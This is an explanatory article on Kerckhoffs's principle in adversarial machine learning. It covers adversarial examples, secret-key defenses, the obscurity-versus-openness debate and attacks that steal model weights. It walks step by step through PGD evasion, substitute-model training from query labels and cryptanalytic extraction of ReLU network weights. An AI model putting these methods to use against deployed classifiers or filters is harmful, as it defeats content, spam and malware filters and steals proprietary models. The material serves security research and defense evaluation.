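# Kerckhoffs's principle and secret-key defenses in adversarial machine learning

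## What does Kerckhoffs's principle say, and how did it reach machine learning?

Kerckhoffs's principle is the rule in security engineering that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows everything about it except a key, a small piece of secret information that the defender picks at random and can replace. The rule comes from nineteenth-century military cryptography. The opposite approach is security through obscurity, in which the defender relies on the attacker not knowing how the system works.

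Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems under attack. One of its central problems is the adversarial example, an input altered so that a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) gets it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. An attacker might alter an obscene picture so that a content filter passes it, or a malicious file so that a virus scanner treats it as harmless. Researchers have proposed many defenses, but some work only while the attacker lacks a particular piece of information, such as the model's internal numbers or the secret order in which pixels are shuffled. Whether such a defense counts as security or obscurity depends on what Kerckhoffs required and why.

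### An army cipher that the enemy may steal

Auguste Kerckhoffs was a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris. Writing in a French military journal in January 1883, Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire*, separated two problems that earlier writers had run together. A few people who want to exchange letters for a short while can get by with almost any ingenious trick. An army needs a system that will serve all its commanders for an unlimited time, and for that he set six requirements:

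1. The system must be indecipherable in practice, if not mathematically.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands.
3. Correspondents must be able to communicate and remember the key without written notes, and to change it at will.
4. It must work over the telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without mental strain or a long list of rules.

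The second requirement is now called Kerckhoffs's principle. By secrecy, Kerckhoffs meant the secrecy of the tables, dictionaries and machines that make up a system's material part, not that of the key. He wrote that even if no clerk is suspected of treachery, a secret apparatus in many hands is at risk in every engagement that any of its holders takes part in. This risk alone made the French army's code dictionary unsuitable, and the need to guard such materials had in effect limited enciphered correspondence to commanders in chief. Kerckhoffs knew that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard had stolen the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

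Kerckhoffs therefore wanted the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a procedure that military schools could teach openly, pupils could describe to anyone, and neighboring countries could copy. He expected this openness to also prevent the blunders that give keys away, because officers would have studied how ciphers are broken.

Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries held that a cipher need only resist for three or four hours, because orders go stale, and that officers could always switch to a new key. Kerckhoffs answered that a besieged commander's report stays sensitive for much longer, and that once the enemy has broken one message, it can read every other message sent under the same key. He considered the ability to change keys essential, but called it a deceptive advantage that nobody should count on through the upheavals of a long campaign. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing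 La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to a reprint of the English translation, observe that readers often forget the clause about replacing keys. That clause belongs with the second requirement, since it covers what the defender does after losing the key, the one thing that was supposed to stay secret. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, takes the two requirements together as a rule that any security system should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each secret is a place where the system can break.

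### The enemy knows the system

In 1949 the American mathematician Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, built the same assumption into a mathematical theory. He defined a secrecy system as a family of reversible transformations $T_1, \dots, T_m$ from messages to cryptograms, each with a probability of being chosen. The key is the index of the chosen transformation. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the family and the probabilities, but not the key. Cryptographers now call the short form of this assumption, "the enemy knows the system", Shannon's maxim.

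Shannon anticipated the objection that real codebreakers often do not know the system, and he gave two replies. First, the definition can treat what the codebreaker doesn't know about the system as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell whether the sender used a substitution, a transposition or a Vigenère cipher, the choice among the three becomes the first part of the key. This makes it possible to measure how much obscurity helps. Three equally likely types of cipher add about 1.6 bits of uncertainty, while a randomly chosen substitution alphabet, with its 26! possibilities, has about 88. By this measure, hiding the design helps, but usually very little. Second, assuming that the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe, and it is realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. Shannon compared this to game theory,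 where the analyst assumes that the opponent discovers one's strategy.

A large number of keys does not by itself make a cipher secure. Shannon calculated that about thirty letters of intercepted English text are enough, in principle, to solve a simple substitution cipher, even though it has 26! possible keys. Each intercepted letter gives the enemy some information about the key, so even a large secret, properly chosen at random, can gradually leak through use.

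Computer engineers reached the same rule while working on shared computers. *Security Design Principles* (2012) recounts that Jerome Saltzer drew up a list of design principles in 1974 from experience with Multics, an early multi-user computer system, and that he and Michael Schroeder expanded it into a widely read tutorial the following year. The tutorial's principle of open design states that a protection mechanism should depend on the possession of keys or passwords, never on the ignorance of potential attackers. Reviewers can then examine the mechanism without weakening it, and skeptical users can check whether it is good enough. Saltzer and Schroeder also thought it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret. They noted that people used to military security agreed that a mechanism must not depend on secrecy, but that some of them would still have kept the design secret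 to make attacks harder and more likely to be detected. People still disagree about whether to use secrecy as an extra layer of protection.

All these versions rest on the fact that a leaked key is easier to replace than a leaked design. After a key leaks, the defender only has to generate and distribute another, without having to invent, build and test a new design and get it to every user.

### Adversarial examples and how attackers find them

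An image classifier is a function $f$ with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. Training sets the weights so as to lower a loss $L$, a quantity that is large when the output $f(x)$ for an image $x$ disagrees with the correct label $y$. The attacker leaves the weights alone and changes the image so as to push the loss back up:

$$\max_{x' :\ \mathcal{D}(x,\,x')\ \le\ \epsilon} L\big(f(x'),\, y\big)$$

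Here $x'$ is the altered image, $\mathcal{D}$ measures how far it differs from the original, and $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest difference the attacker may introduce. For images, $\mathcal{D}$ is often the largest change to any pixel value. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can move each value by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255, which should leave the picture's true content unchanged.

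Such budgets are a restrictive convention. A virus writer, for example, can change a file as much as they like, provided the virus still runs. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that the convention does not match real threats well. They keep it because it is precise, and because a model that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with fewer limits.

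Researchers report two figures for a defended classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Finding the true maximum in the formula is usually intractable for a neural network, so researchers measure robust accuracy by running a particular attack and counting the inputs that are still classified correctly. A better attack can only lower that count, so a high robust accuracy may mean that the defense is strong or that the attack was poor.

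The usual starting point for attacks with a per-pixel budget is projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Aleksander Mądry and colleagues described in 2017. It goes as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus random noise that stays within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. Move every value a small fixed distance in the harmful direction.
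3. Pull any value that has left the budget, or the valid range for pixels, back to the nearest permitted value. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising.

Step 2 requires the weights. An attacker without them has two ways around the problem.

In a transfer attack, the attacker trains a substitute model, runs PGD on it, and sends the result to the target. This often works because an image that fools one network tends to fool others, even those with a different architecture and different training data. Carlini and colleagues advise making the substitute as similar to the target as possible and keeping the examples that the substitute misclassifies with high confidence. Publishing the architecture and training data therefore helps the attacker build a better substitute, but transfer attacks can still work when the defender publishes nothing.

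A query attack needs no substitute model. The attacker submits chosen inputs to the target and works from its outputs. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can change the image slightly, note how the scores change, and estimate the gradient numerically. The simplest method uses two queries for each value in the image. A small color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so one step of the attack takes 6,144 queries. Better methods use fewer queries by estimating the gradient from changes in random directions. If the target returns only a label, the attacker can still use the Boundary Attack, which moves along the border between two classes and keeps only the moves that leave the image misclassified. According to Carlini and colleagues, it often finds changes as small as those found by the best gradient attacks, but it needs many more queries.

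Researchers sort these situations by what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the whole model, including its weights, while in the black-box setting, the attacker has only the model's outputs, or nothing at all. The gray-box setting falls between these. For instance, the attacker may know the architecture and training data but not the weights, or the entire defense except for its key. Usage varies for this last case. Carlini and colleagues count an evaluation as white-box even if the defender holds back a small cryptographic-style secret, so exactly what the attacker lacked matters more than the label on a result.

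### From spam filters to image classifiers

People were attacking machine learning systems before anyone worried about attacks on image classifiers. Spam filters of the early 2000s learned from users' mail which words indicate spam, and spammers adapted. In 2004 John Graham-Cumming described an attack in which the spammer trains a second filter on the first filter's responses, then uses it to find words that get a message past the first. This attack combines a query attack with a transfer attack and does not require knowledge of the target's internals.

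In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) described attacks on learning systems in general terms, with a network intrusion detector as the running example. They assumed that the learning algorithm is common knowledge, and called this standard security practice. They also explained that an attacker who knows the algorithm may need only a few well-chosen probes, whereas one who doesn't know what kind of boundary separates permitted from forbidden traffic may need a number proportional to the size of the input space.

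Barreno and colleagues adopted the principle only in part. They listed information hiding as a possible defense against every kind of attack that probes a finished system, and they thought that keeping the input features secret might be realistic for a system with few deployments. Kerckhoffs's argument from numbers applies here too, because if many organizations run the same detector, an attacker with one copy can test intrusions on it until one passes, then use that one against all the others. They were doubtful about keeping training data secret, since an attacker usually already knows something about the problem. They listed how much secrecy matters as an open question.

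Later papers from the same circle tended to assume a stronger attacker. In *The security of machine learning*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010) assumed that the attacker knows the training algorithm and, in many cases, part or all of the training set. They thought this was accurate in most cases, and they preferred to overestimate the attacker if it was wrong. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) modeled the contest as a game in which the defender first chooses a learning algorithm and the attacker, possibly knowing that choice, then picks an attack. Shannon had made the same comparison with games six decades earlier.

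Huang and colleagues also had evidence that an attack can succeed with only partial knowledge. They attacked SpamBayes, a spam filter that scores messages by the words in them, by adding doctored messages to its training data. One version aimed to make the filter block a particular legitimate email that the attacker had not read in full. The attacker guessed each word of the email with a probability of one half, and the inbox held 5,000 messages. The attack was highly effective even when doctored messages made up only a small percentage of the training set.

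Battista Biggio and colleagues adopted the full-knowledge assumption in their 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, which studied attacks that corrupt the training data of a then-popular type of classifier. Their attacker knows the learning algorithm and the training data. They admitted that knowledge of the training data is generally unrealistic, but gave two reasons for assuming it, much like Shannon's two replies: a real attacker could gather substitute data from the same source, and the assumption yields a worst-case analysis.

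From 2013 on, papers showed that neural networks for image recognition also fail on slightly altered inputs. Researchers proposed defenses, but most were later broken. Carlini and colleagues cite seventeen works from 2016 to early 2019 that exposed wrong or incomplete evaluations. One recurrent fault was gradient masking, in which a defense makes the model's gradients useless or misleading. Projected gradient descent (PGD) then fails to find the harmful inputs, so the measured robust accuracy is high even though those inputs still exist. An attacker who knows what the defense does can recover a usable direction by querying the model or choosing a different loss, or can craft the attack on a substitute model instead.

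These defenses were public, but their tests relied on obscurity, because testing a new defense only against existing attacks assumes an attacker who has not read the paper. Some researchers openly studied this case as the zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know that a defense is present. In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used it to show that certain defenses failed even against such a weak attacker. Later papers cited their work to justify testing against nothing stronger, and by 2019 Carlini and Wagner regretted not having made their purpose explicit.

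A guideline published that year by Carlini and eight colleagues at Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen assumes by default that the attacker has full knowledge of the defense. It cites Kerckhoffs by name and holds that a defender cannot reasonably expect to keep the defense algorithm secret, even if the attacker has no access to the model. The researchers ask every designer to mount an adaptive attack, one built for the particular defense by someone who understands how it works, and they consider tests without one to be of very limited use. They concentrate on the white-box case because a defense that survives there will also survive an attacker who knows less, whereas the reverse does not follow. They also ask designers to publish their code and trained models, applying open design in practice. Researchers who examined a batch of defenses from a leading conference in 2018 had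 spent five times as long rebuilding them as evaluating their security.

The guideline leaves some room for context. Carlini and colleagues accept that a team protecting one spam detector from attackers who cannot reach the model directly will evaluate it differently from a team that wants to know the worst-case behavior of a self-driving car's vision system. This difference matters because a secret can only hinder an opponent. There is no opponent when the purpose is to find out how a car's camera software copes with rare natural conditions, or how far machine vision still lags behind human vision. For those purposes, a defense that depends on a secret has not made the underlying model any better.

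### A system with only one key

For those who do face an opponent, the guideline allows a secret modeled on a cryptographic key, provided that it is easy to replace and that queries do not reveal it. Some designers of intrusion detectors had already tried to build in a key. This is difficult because an ordinary classifier, unlike a cipher, has no input for one. Training combines an algorithm and data into a single fixed function, which processes every input in the same way, whether or not the sender is honest.

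Shannon considered the corresponding case in cryptography, a system with one transformation and therefore one possible key, and concluded that it has no secrecy. Protection comes from the other keys that might have been used. The weights of a commercial model may be hidden, but they come from a long training run rather than a quick random draw. In that respect they are more like the army's code dictionary than a word that an officer can memorize and change. To follow Kerckhoffs, a defender would need a large family of classifiers that all do the job, a quick way to choose one at random, and some reason to believe that an attack prepared against one will fail against the rest. This raises the question of which part of a classifier, if any, can serve as the key.

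## What may a defense legitimately keep secret?

Defenders of classifiers have tried to hide the weights, a processing step that the image passes through first, and the random numbers that the system draws for each query. Carlini and colleagues expect a defender to justify any such secret, and they name two conditions that it should meet at the least:

1. The secret must be easy to replace. If it leaks, the defender needs an efficient procedure for generating a new one.
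2. Queries must not reveal it. An attacker who can send inputs and read the answers should learn nothing about the secret.

### A secret that one subtraction reveals

As an example of a bad secret, Carlini and colleagues describe a defender who picks one random vector and adds it to every output of the network. Suppose that the network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and birds, and gives one photograph the scores 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. If the secret vector is (−0.15, 0.05, 0.10), users see 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20. An attacker who has the public part of the system runs the same photograph through a private copy and subtracts:

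$$(0.55,\ 0.25,\ 0.20) - (0.70,\ 0.20,\ 0.10) = (-0.15,\ 0.05,\ 0.10)$$

One query has revealed the whole secret vector, so the attacker can now remove it from every later answer. The defender can draw a new vector instantly, but another query will reveal it too.

Suppose the defender draws a fresh vector for every query from a publicly known distribution. The attacker can still recover a vector by subtraction, but the defender will not use that vector again. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of secret as consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle. It may still offer little protection, because an attacker can average out the noise. If the noise on each score has a standard deviation of 0.1, sending the same image 100 times and averaging the answers reduces the standard deviation to 0.01. Attacks on randomized classifiers rely on this kind of averaging.

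Taken literally, the second condition is very strict. If a system's answers depend on its key, each answer carries some information about the key. Shannon showed that the same holds for ciphers, and modern cryptographers settle for making the key infeasible to compute from what leaks. A defender of a classifier can adopt a similar standard, but then has to state how many queries and how much computation the attacker may use.

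### Why a huge number of keys proves nothing

Cryptographers also want enough possible keys that nobody can try them all. DVD copy protection had too few. *Gaming security by obscurity* (Pavlovic, 2011) recounts that any computer fast enough to play a disc could find the key by brute force within 18 seconds. The key also had to be on the disc for the disc to play, so an attacker could learn where to look.

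Secret-key defenses for classifiers rarely have too few possible keys. A defender who rearranges the 1,024 pixels of a small image in a secret order has 1,024! orders to choose from. That number has 2,640 digits, while the number of possible 128-bit keys, a common size in cryptography, has 39. But Shannon's substitution cipher could be broken despite its vast number of keys, because an attacker doesn't have to try keys one at a time.

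With a good cipher, a key that is wrong by even one bit decrypts the message to gibberish, so a nearly right key is useless. Without that property, a long key adds little security. A 128-bit key consists of 16 bytes, each with 256 possible values. If the system revealed when a single byte was right, an attacker could find the bytes one by one in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 trials. Image classifiers, by their nature, tend to make a nearly right key useful. Someone who knows the secret pixel order except for two swapped positions can produce almost the same picture as someone who knows all of it.

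An attacker may also have no need of the key. Write $f_k$ for the classifier with the defender's key $k$, and $x'_j$ for an altered image that the attacker has prepared against a copy with some other key $j$. The defender should want to know

$$\Pr_{j,\,k}\big[f_k(x'_j) \neq y\big],$$

the probability that an image prepared with the wrong key still fools the real system. The number of keys affects this only through the tiny chance that $j$ and $k$ happen to coincide. If 60 of every 100 such images work, the defense fails 60 percent of the time, however many keys it has. A large key space rules out exhaustive search and nothing else.

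Finally, cryptographers know how much work it takes to change a key, and for a cipher it takes little. Changing a classifier's key may require retraining the classifier if the key affected its training.

### Four tests for a proposed secret

These requirements translate into four tests that a reader can apply to any defense with a secret in it.

1. Leak the key and measure. Give the attacker everything, including the key, and record the robust accuracy. A low figure doesn't disqualify the defense, since a cipher also fails completely when its key leaks. It does show how much depends on keeping the key. If robust accuracy stays high, the model is robust in its own right and the key is a bonus.
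2. Replace the key and measure the cost. Count the computing time, the work of updating every deployed copy, and any loss of clean accuracy. Then try the attacks that worked under the old key on the system with the new one. If they still work, the replacement has achieved nothing.
3. Try to extract the key. The attacker should know the design and have a stated number of queries. Partial recovery counts, because part of a key may be enough.
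4. Attack the live system that holds the real key. A query attack needs only the system's answers, and a transfer attack can start from a copy with a different key. A defense can keep its key perfectly safe and still lose to either.

The fixed vector can be replaced, but an attacker can extract it. Hidden weights seem the hardest of the three to replace. Fresh noise takes no effort to replace, but it still has to withstand an attack on the live system.

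Live systems can also be harder to attack than experiments suggest. Researchers have reported query attacks that fool image classifiers more than 95 percent of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, these attacks do worse against commercial cloud services, and the earlier figures came partly from common evaluation mistakes.

### A countermeasure with no key

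*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (Etim, Erol and Szefer, 2026) proposes and tests a similar countermeasure. The attacker wants to learn what image another customer's classifier is processing, rather than make it err. The two customers share a reprogrammable chip, and the attacker's circuit senses small voltage drops caused by the victim's computation. The size of the drop depends on the number of 1s in a pixel value's binary form. That number has little to do with brightness; for example, 127 has seven 1s and 128 has only one. The countermeasure therefore uses a fixed table to replace each pixel value with one that has a different number of 1s and is at most 30, 60 or 90 brightness steps away.

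Anyone who knows the rule can rebuild the table, so Etim and colleagues assumed an attacker who does so and retrains on altered pictures. They simulated this with five image-recognition models and 50,000 test images. At the largest setting, retraining raised the accuracy of all five models by 2 to 11 percentage points. At the smaller settings, it helped three models and slightly hurt two, but there the table had hardly hindered the attacker even before retraining, though it did hinder the victim. At the smallest setting, the accuracy of VGG-19, an older network, fell from 72.4 to 28.5 percent on the victim's side, while the attacker's version fell only from 63.6 to 60.6 percent.

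Citing Kerckhoffs's principle, the three researchers write, "We therefore do not claim security against an adaptive adversary." They call their method obfuscation and suggest that a better one would use a new secret pattern for each image. The results in the table would have looked better under a less demanding evaluation, since in a test on a handful of selected images, with no retraining, the method had stopped most of the attacker's models from recognizing most of the images.

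### The case for obscurity

All of this assumes an attacker who has studied the defense. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), who include researchers from Meta and the security company Norton, doubt that this describes most real attackers. They argue that an attacker with enough resources can always succeed, so security measures exist to raise the attacker's costs, and hiding a design is worthwhile if it costs the attacker more than the defender. They also point out that some deployed systems are invisible to the people they act on. A spammer may not learn whether a model blocked a post, when it did so, or whether another part of the system was responsible, and a query attack needs that feedback to work.

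Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and the few others they examined closely used tricks that have been around for decades. They conclude that defenses that stop only poorly informed attackers have value, because such attackers are more common. They concede that they can't prove what real attackers do. Their sample would also miss any page that the detector misclassified with high confidence, which is the result a strong gradient attack would aim for, because it included only pages with uncertain results.

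Even if they are right about the attackers, secrecy may not be what stops them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the argument for network intrusion detectors, but notes that the most practical attacks on these systems are blind changes to the traffic. Such attacks require neither knowledge of the model nor any queries, so hiding the model does nothing against them. Apruzzese and colleagues also describe a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past hidden detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied on their expertise in phishing. The winners were also the last to submit, so the query count understates how much time they spent, but the secrecy of the detectors only slowed them down.

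Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of keeping secret whether a model has a defense against adversarial examples. In an experiment with nine transfer attacks and 181 models, they found that attackers do better when their substitute model and the target are both defended or both undefended. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, attacks from undefended substitutes lowered the accuracy of undefended targets by 49 percentage points more than attacks from the best defended substitute. Against defended targets, even the weakest defended substitute did better than the undefended ones, but only by about 5 points. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the corresponding gaps were 25 and 2 points.

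Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a company may be safer if it doesn't disclose whether its model has a defense. By their own figures, though, this secrecy mainly protects models without one. The secret also contains at most one bit of information in Shannon's sense, so an attacker who gets two attempts can prepare one image for a defended model and another for an undefended one.

Pavlovic makes a more theoretical case. Cryptographers no longer assume that the attacker has unlimited computing power, and Pavlovic asks why they still assume that the attacker will think of every attack that exists. Pavlovic concedes that designs are hard to hide. Unlike encrypted data, a disguised program has to run while staying secret, and theorists have proved that some programs can't do both. Pavlovic therefore assumes that the attacker can read the code, and looks for protection in the difficulty of inventing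 an attack.

The logical distance $\mathcal{D}(S, A)$ measures that difficulty. It is the running time of the shortest program that turns the code of a system $S$ into the code of an attack $A$; if several programs are equally short, the fastest one counts. A system is logically secure if this distance is large for every attack on it. Pavlovic imagines a system that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are far harder to solve than to check. Such a proof very likely exists, so an attack may well exist too, but nobody has found the proof.

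This gives little support to a defender who wants to hide a design, because the attacker in the argument has already read it. The defender also can't use the distance as a measurement, since no general procedure can find the shortest program for such a task. Once one person has invented an attack, others can copy it, and the defender has no new key to issue.

### The case for openness

In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) present the security community's experience to AI developers. They grant that attackers may have a harder time if a developer builds a system as well as possible and then keeps quiet about how it works. But they object to relying on secrecy as the main protection, because it creates a false sense of security. They also object that secrecy does harm over the years, because outsiders can't find and report flaws. Their example is anonymized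 data. Organizations published supposedly anonymous records, including some from AOL and Netflix, and took the risk seriously only after researchers showed how to identify the people in them.

Hall and colleagues also describe how AI differs from ordinary software. A model's behavior depends on its training data, which the developer may be unable to publish for legal or ethical reasons. Developers also train systems to score well on some measure, and people who know the measure may learn to game it. The researchers see no good parallel to this in computer security, so they don't ask developers to publish everything.

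The security community's view has long rested more on experience than on proof. Park and Park (2026), in *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"*, try to supply a proof (Sunoo Park is an author of both papers). In their model, hackers choose which system to search for flaws. Well-meaning hackers report what they find, and malicious ones exploit it, usually for a larger reward. Closed systems are harder to examine, which deters well-meaning hackers more than malicious ones, so a larger share of the hackers who examine a closed system are malicious. Park and Park prove that, with enough hackers, a malicious one is more likely to be the first to find a flaw in a closed system than in an open one. The required number can be modest, because if hackers choose independently and a system attracts five on average, the chance that nobody examines it is below 1 percent. The proof assumes that at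 least some well-meaning hackers can examine open systems with no effort, and it doesn't directly extend to cases where everyone needs a little effort.

The model also assumes that the owner can fix a reported flaw, which is more often true of ordinary software than of classifiers. If someone reports an adversarial image, the developer can add it to the training data, but countless similar images may still fool the classifier. Openness is more useful when it concerns the defense method itself, because a published attack can warn people against a weak method before they rely on it.

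## Can a defense rely on hidden model weights?

Companies that sell access to a classifier usually keep its weights secret, mainly because training is expensive and a copy would spare a competitor that expense. The secrecy also hinders attackers, since projected gradient descent (PGD) requires the weights. However, weights make a poor key. Even a network for small photographs often has more than a million of them. The defender can replace them only by retraining, and because of transfer the new network will probably misclassify many of the same altered images. If the classifier runs inside a product, every customer receives a copy of the weights. Even when it runs on the company's own server, each answer reveals something about them.

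An attacker can get around hidden weights by training an imitation of the model, calculating the weights from the model's outputs, or extracting the model from a product that contains it.

### Training a substitute from the answers

Early transfer attacks assumed that the attacker had a large set of labeled data on which to train a substitute. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that the attacker can get labels by querying the target. They uploaded 50,000 handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a classifier on them. The classifier was 94.97 percent accurate on clean images. They never saw its architecture or weights, and could only send it an image and read the predicted digit, without a confidence score.

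Sending random noise didn't produce a useful substitute, so the researchers used the substitute itself to choose the queries:

1. Collect a few typical images. In one run they took 150 digits from a standard test set, and in another they drew 100 digits by hand on a laptop trackpad.
2. Send the images to the service and record its labels.
3. Train the substitute on the labeled images.
4. For each image, work out whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the substitute's score for the recorded label. Move every value a small step in that direction to make a new image.
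5. Add the new images to the collection, which doubles its size, and return to step 2.

The new images lie in directions where the substitute's output changes quickly, so the service's labels for them help correct the substitute's boundaries between classes.

Six rounds of doubling turned the 100 trackpad digits into 6,400 images. The substitute trained on them recognized only 67 percent of test digits, yet images altered to fool it also fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.72 percent of the time. With the substitute that started from test-set digits, the rate was 84.24 percent. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, nearly ten times the 8/255 common for photographs, though people could still read the digits. Papernot and colleagues then attacked digit classifiers they had trained on Amazon's and Google's services, succeeding 96.19 and 88.94 percent of the time with 800 queries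 each.

These figures are old, and the targets were easier than they sound. The services were commercial, but the researchers had used them to train simple models of their own. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues pointed out in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) that the Google service trained models on the customer's data, whereas Google had trained its ready-made image recognition service on large amounts of its own data. The experiment therefore doesn't show that 800 queries are enough against a large commercial model, though it does show that an attacker can do a lot of damage with a rather poor copy. In a second experiment, on traffic signs, attacks made with a 60 percent accurate substitute transferred at least as well as those made with 71 percent accurate substitutes.

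In the same paper, the researchers tested adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images along with normal ones, against attackers with and without the target's weights. When they trained with a budget of 0.15 and attacked with 0.3, an attacker who used the target's own weights succeeded 10.12 percent of the time, while one who used a substitute model succeeded 38.54 percent of the time. The substitute worked better because it wasn't affected by the target's gradient masking. When they trained with the full budget of 0.3, the rates fell to 0.91 and 1.31 percent. The protection came from the training, and hiding the weights would have added nothing. Both attackers used a quick single-step method, however, so the low rates are weak evidence of how the model would fare against PGD.

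### Calculating the weights

A substitute only imitates its target. Model extraction, in the strict sense, recovers the weights themselves, up to changes that make no difference to the output. It is easiest for logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results with a constant $b$, and converts the sum into a probability $p$. Anyone who sees $p$ can reverse the conversion:

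$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w \cdot x + b$$

The attacker chose $x$ and has read $p$, so each query yields one linear equation in the unknown weights. With enough equations, the attacker can solve for all the weights. Florian Tramèr and colleagues used such equations to attack commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). They needed 650 queries and 70 seconds for a digit classifier hosted by Amazon, and 1,485 queries for a second Amazon model. Decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no questions, don't yield such equations, so the researchers used another method for a tree on the service BigML, which took 1,150 queries.

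Neural networks are harder because they are not linear, but many are linear in pieces. Their neurons often use a rule called ReLU, which outputs the neuron's weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As the input changes, the network's output follows a straight line until some neuron switches on or off, and the attacker looks for the points where the line bends.

Suppose a neuron with two inputs computes $\max(0,\ 2a - b)$. An attacker doesn't know the weights 2 and −1 but has found a point where the neuron is about to switch on, $a = 1$, $b = 2$. The attacker moves $a$ up and down by 0.1 and reads outputs of 0.2 and 0. Adding these, subtracting twice the output at the starting point, which is 0, and dividing by 0.1 gives 2. Doing the same with $b$ gives 1. One weight is therefore twice as large as the other in magnitude, but either could be negative. To compare their signs, the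 attacker repeats the calculation, moving both inputs together. The result would be 3 if the signs matched, but it is 1, so they differ. The weights must be (2, −1) or (−2, 1), up to a scale factor that the next layer can compensate for.

A further step determines which of the two it is. The attacker repeats this for every neuron in the first layer, removes that layer's effect by calculation, and then attacks the second layer in the same way. Nicholas Carlini, Matthew Jagielski and Ilya Mironov introduced this attack for networks of any depth in 2020. They argued that extraction is a codebreaking problem, because a network alternates linear and nonlinear steps as a cipher does, with weights in place of the key.

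Their attack needed a manageable number of queries, but its computing time grew exponentially with the number of neurons. Isaac Canales-Martínez and colleagues reduced the computing time to polynomial in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2023) and applied their techniques to a CIFAR-10 network with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and about 1.2 million parameters. However, according to Ito, Miura and Todo in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026), no one demonstrated the complete process on trained deep networks until 2026.

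These attacks assumed that the attacker knows the number and size of the layers, which a company can also hide. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that hiding them doesn't help much. The attacker guesses that a layer has one neuron, then two, and so on, and tries to extract the weights under each guess. A wrong guess shows up in the recovered weights. If it is three neurons too high, for example, the weights recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. On one server, the attack recovered a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 64 neurons in between 44 minutes and two and a half hours, depending on the variant. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar attack on convolutional networks, which scan an image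 with small filters. The position of the zeros among the recovered weights shows how large the filters are and how far apart they are applied. The attack recovered the architecture of every network tested.

A more effective precaution is to return only the label. The attacker then can't measure the output, but can still trace the border between two labels, which bends wherever a neuron switches. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (2024), by Carlini and four others, describes a way of extracting the weights this way in polynomial time. For trained networks, however, they tested a crucial step by reading the network's internal states, which a real attacker can't do. Ito, Miura and Todo questioned the method's efficiency in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), because the number of queries can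 grow exponentially with depth. Their own 2026 attack uses only labels. It recovered every neuron that was active on more than 1 percent of random inputs, and the copied networks agreed with the originals on 98.5 to 100 percent of 100,000 further inputs, though these were random noise rather than pictures of digits.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Network | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Confidence scores | Logistic regression for digits | 650 |
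| Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov, 2020 | Raw output | 80 inputs, hidden layers of 40 and 20 | About 690,000 |
| Shen and colleagues, 2026 | Raw outputs, layer sizes unknown | 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 | 8.4 to 13.6 million |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels only | 784 inputs, four hidden layers of 16 | 5.3 billion |
| Ito and colleagues, 2026 | Labels only | 784 inputs, six hidden layers of 16 | 106 billion |

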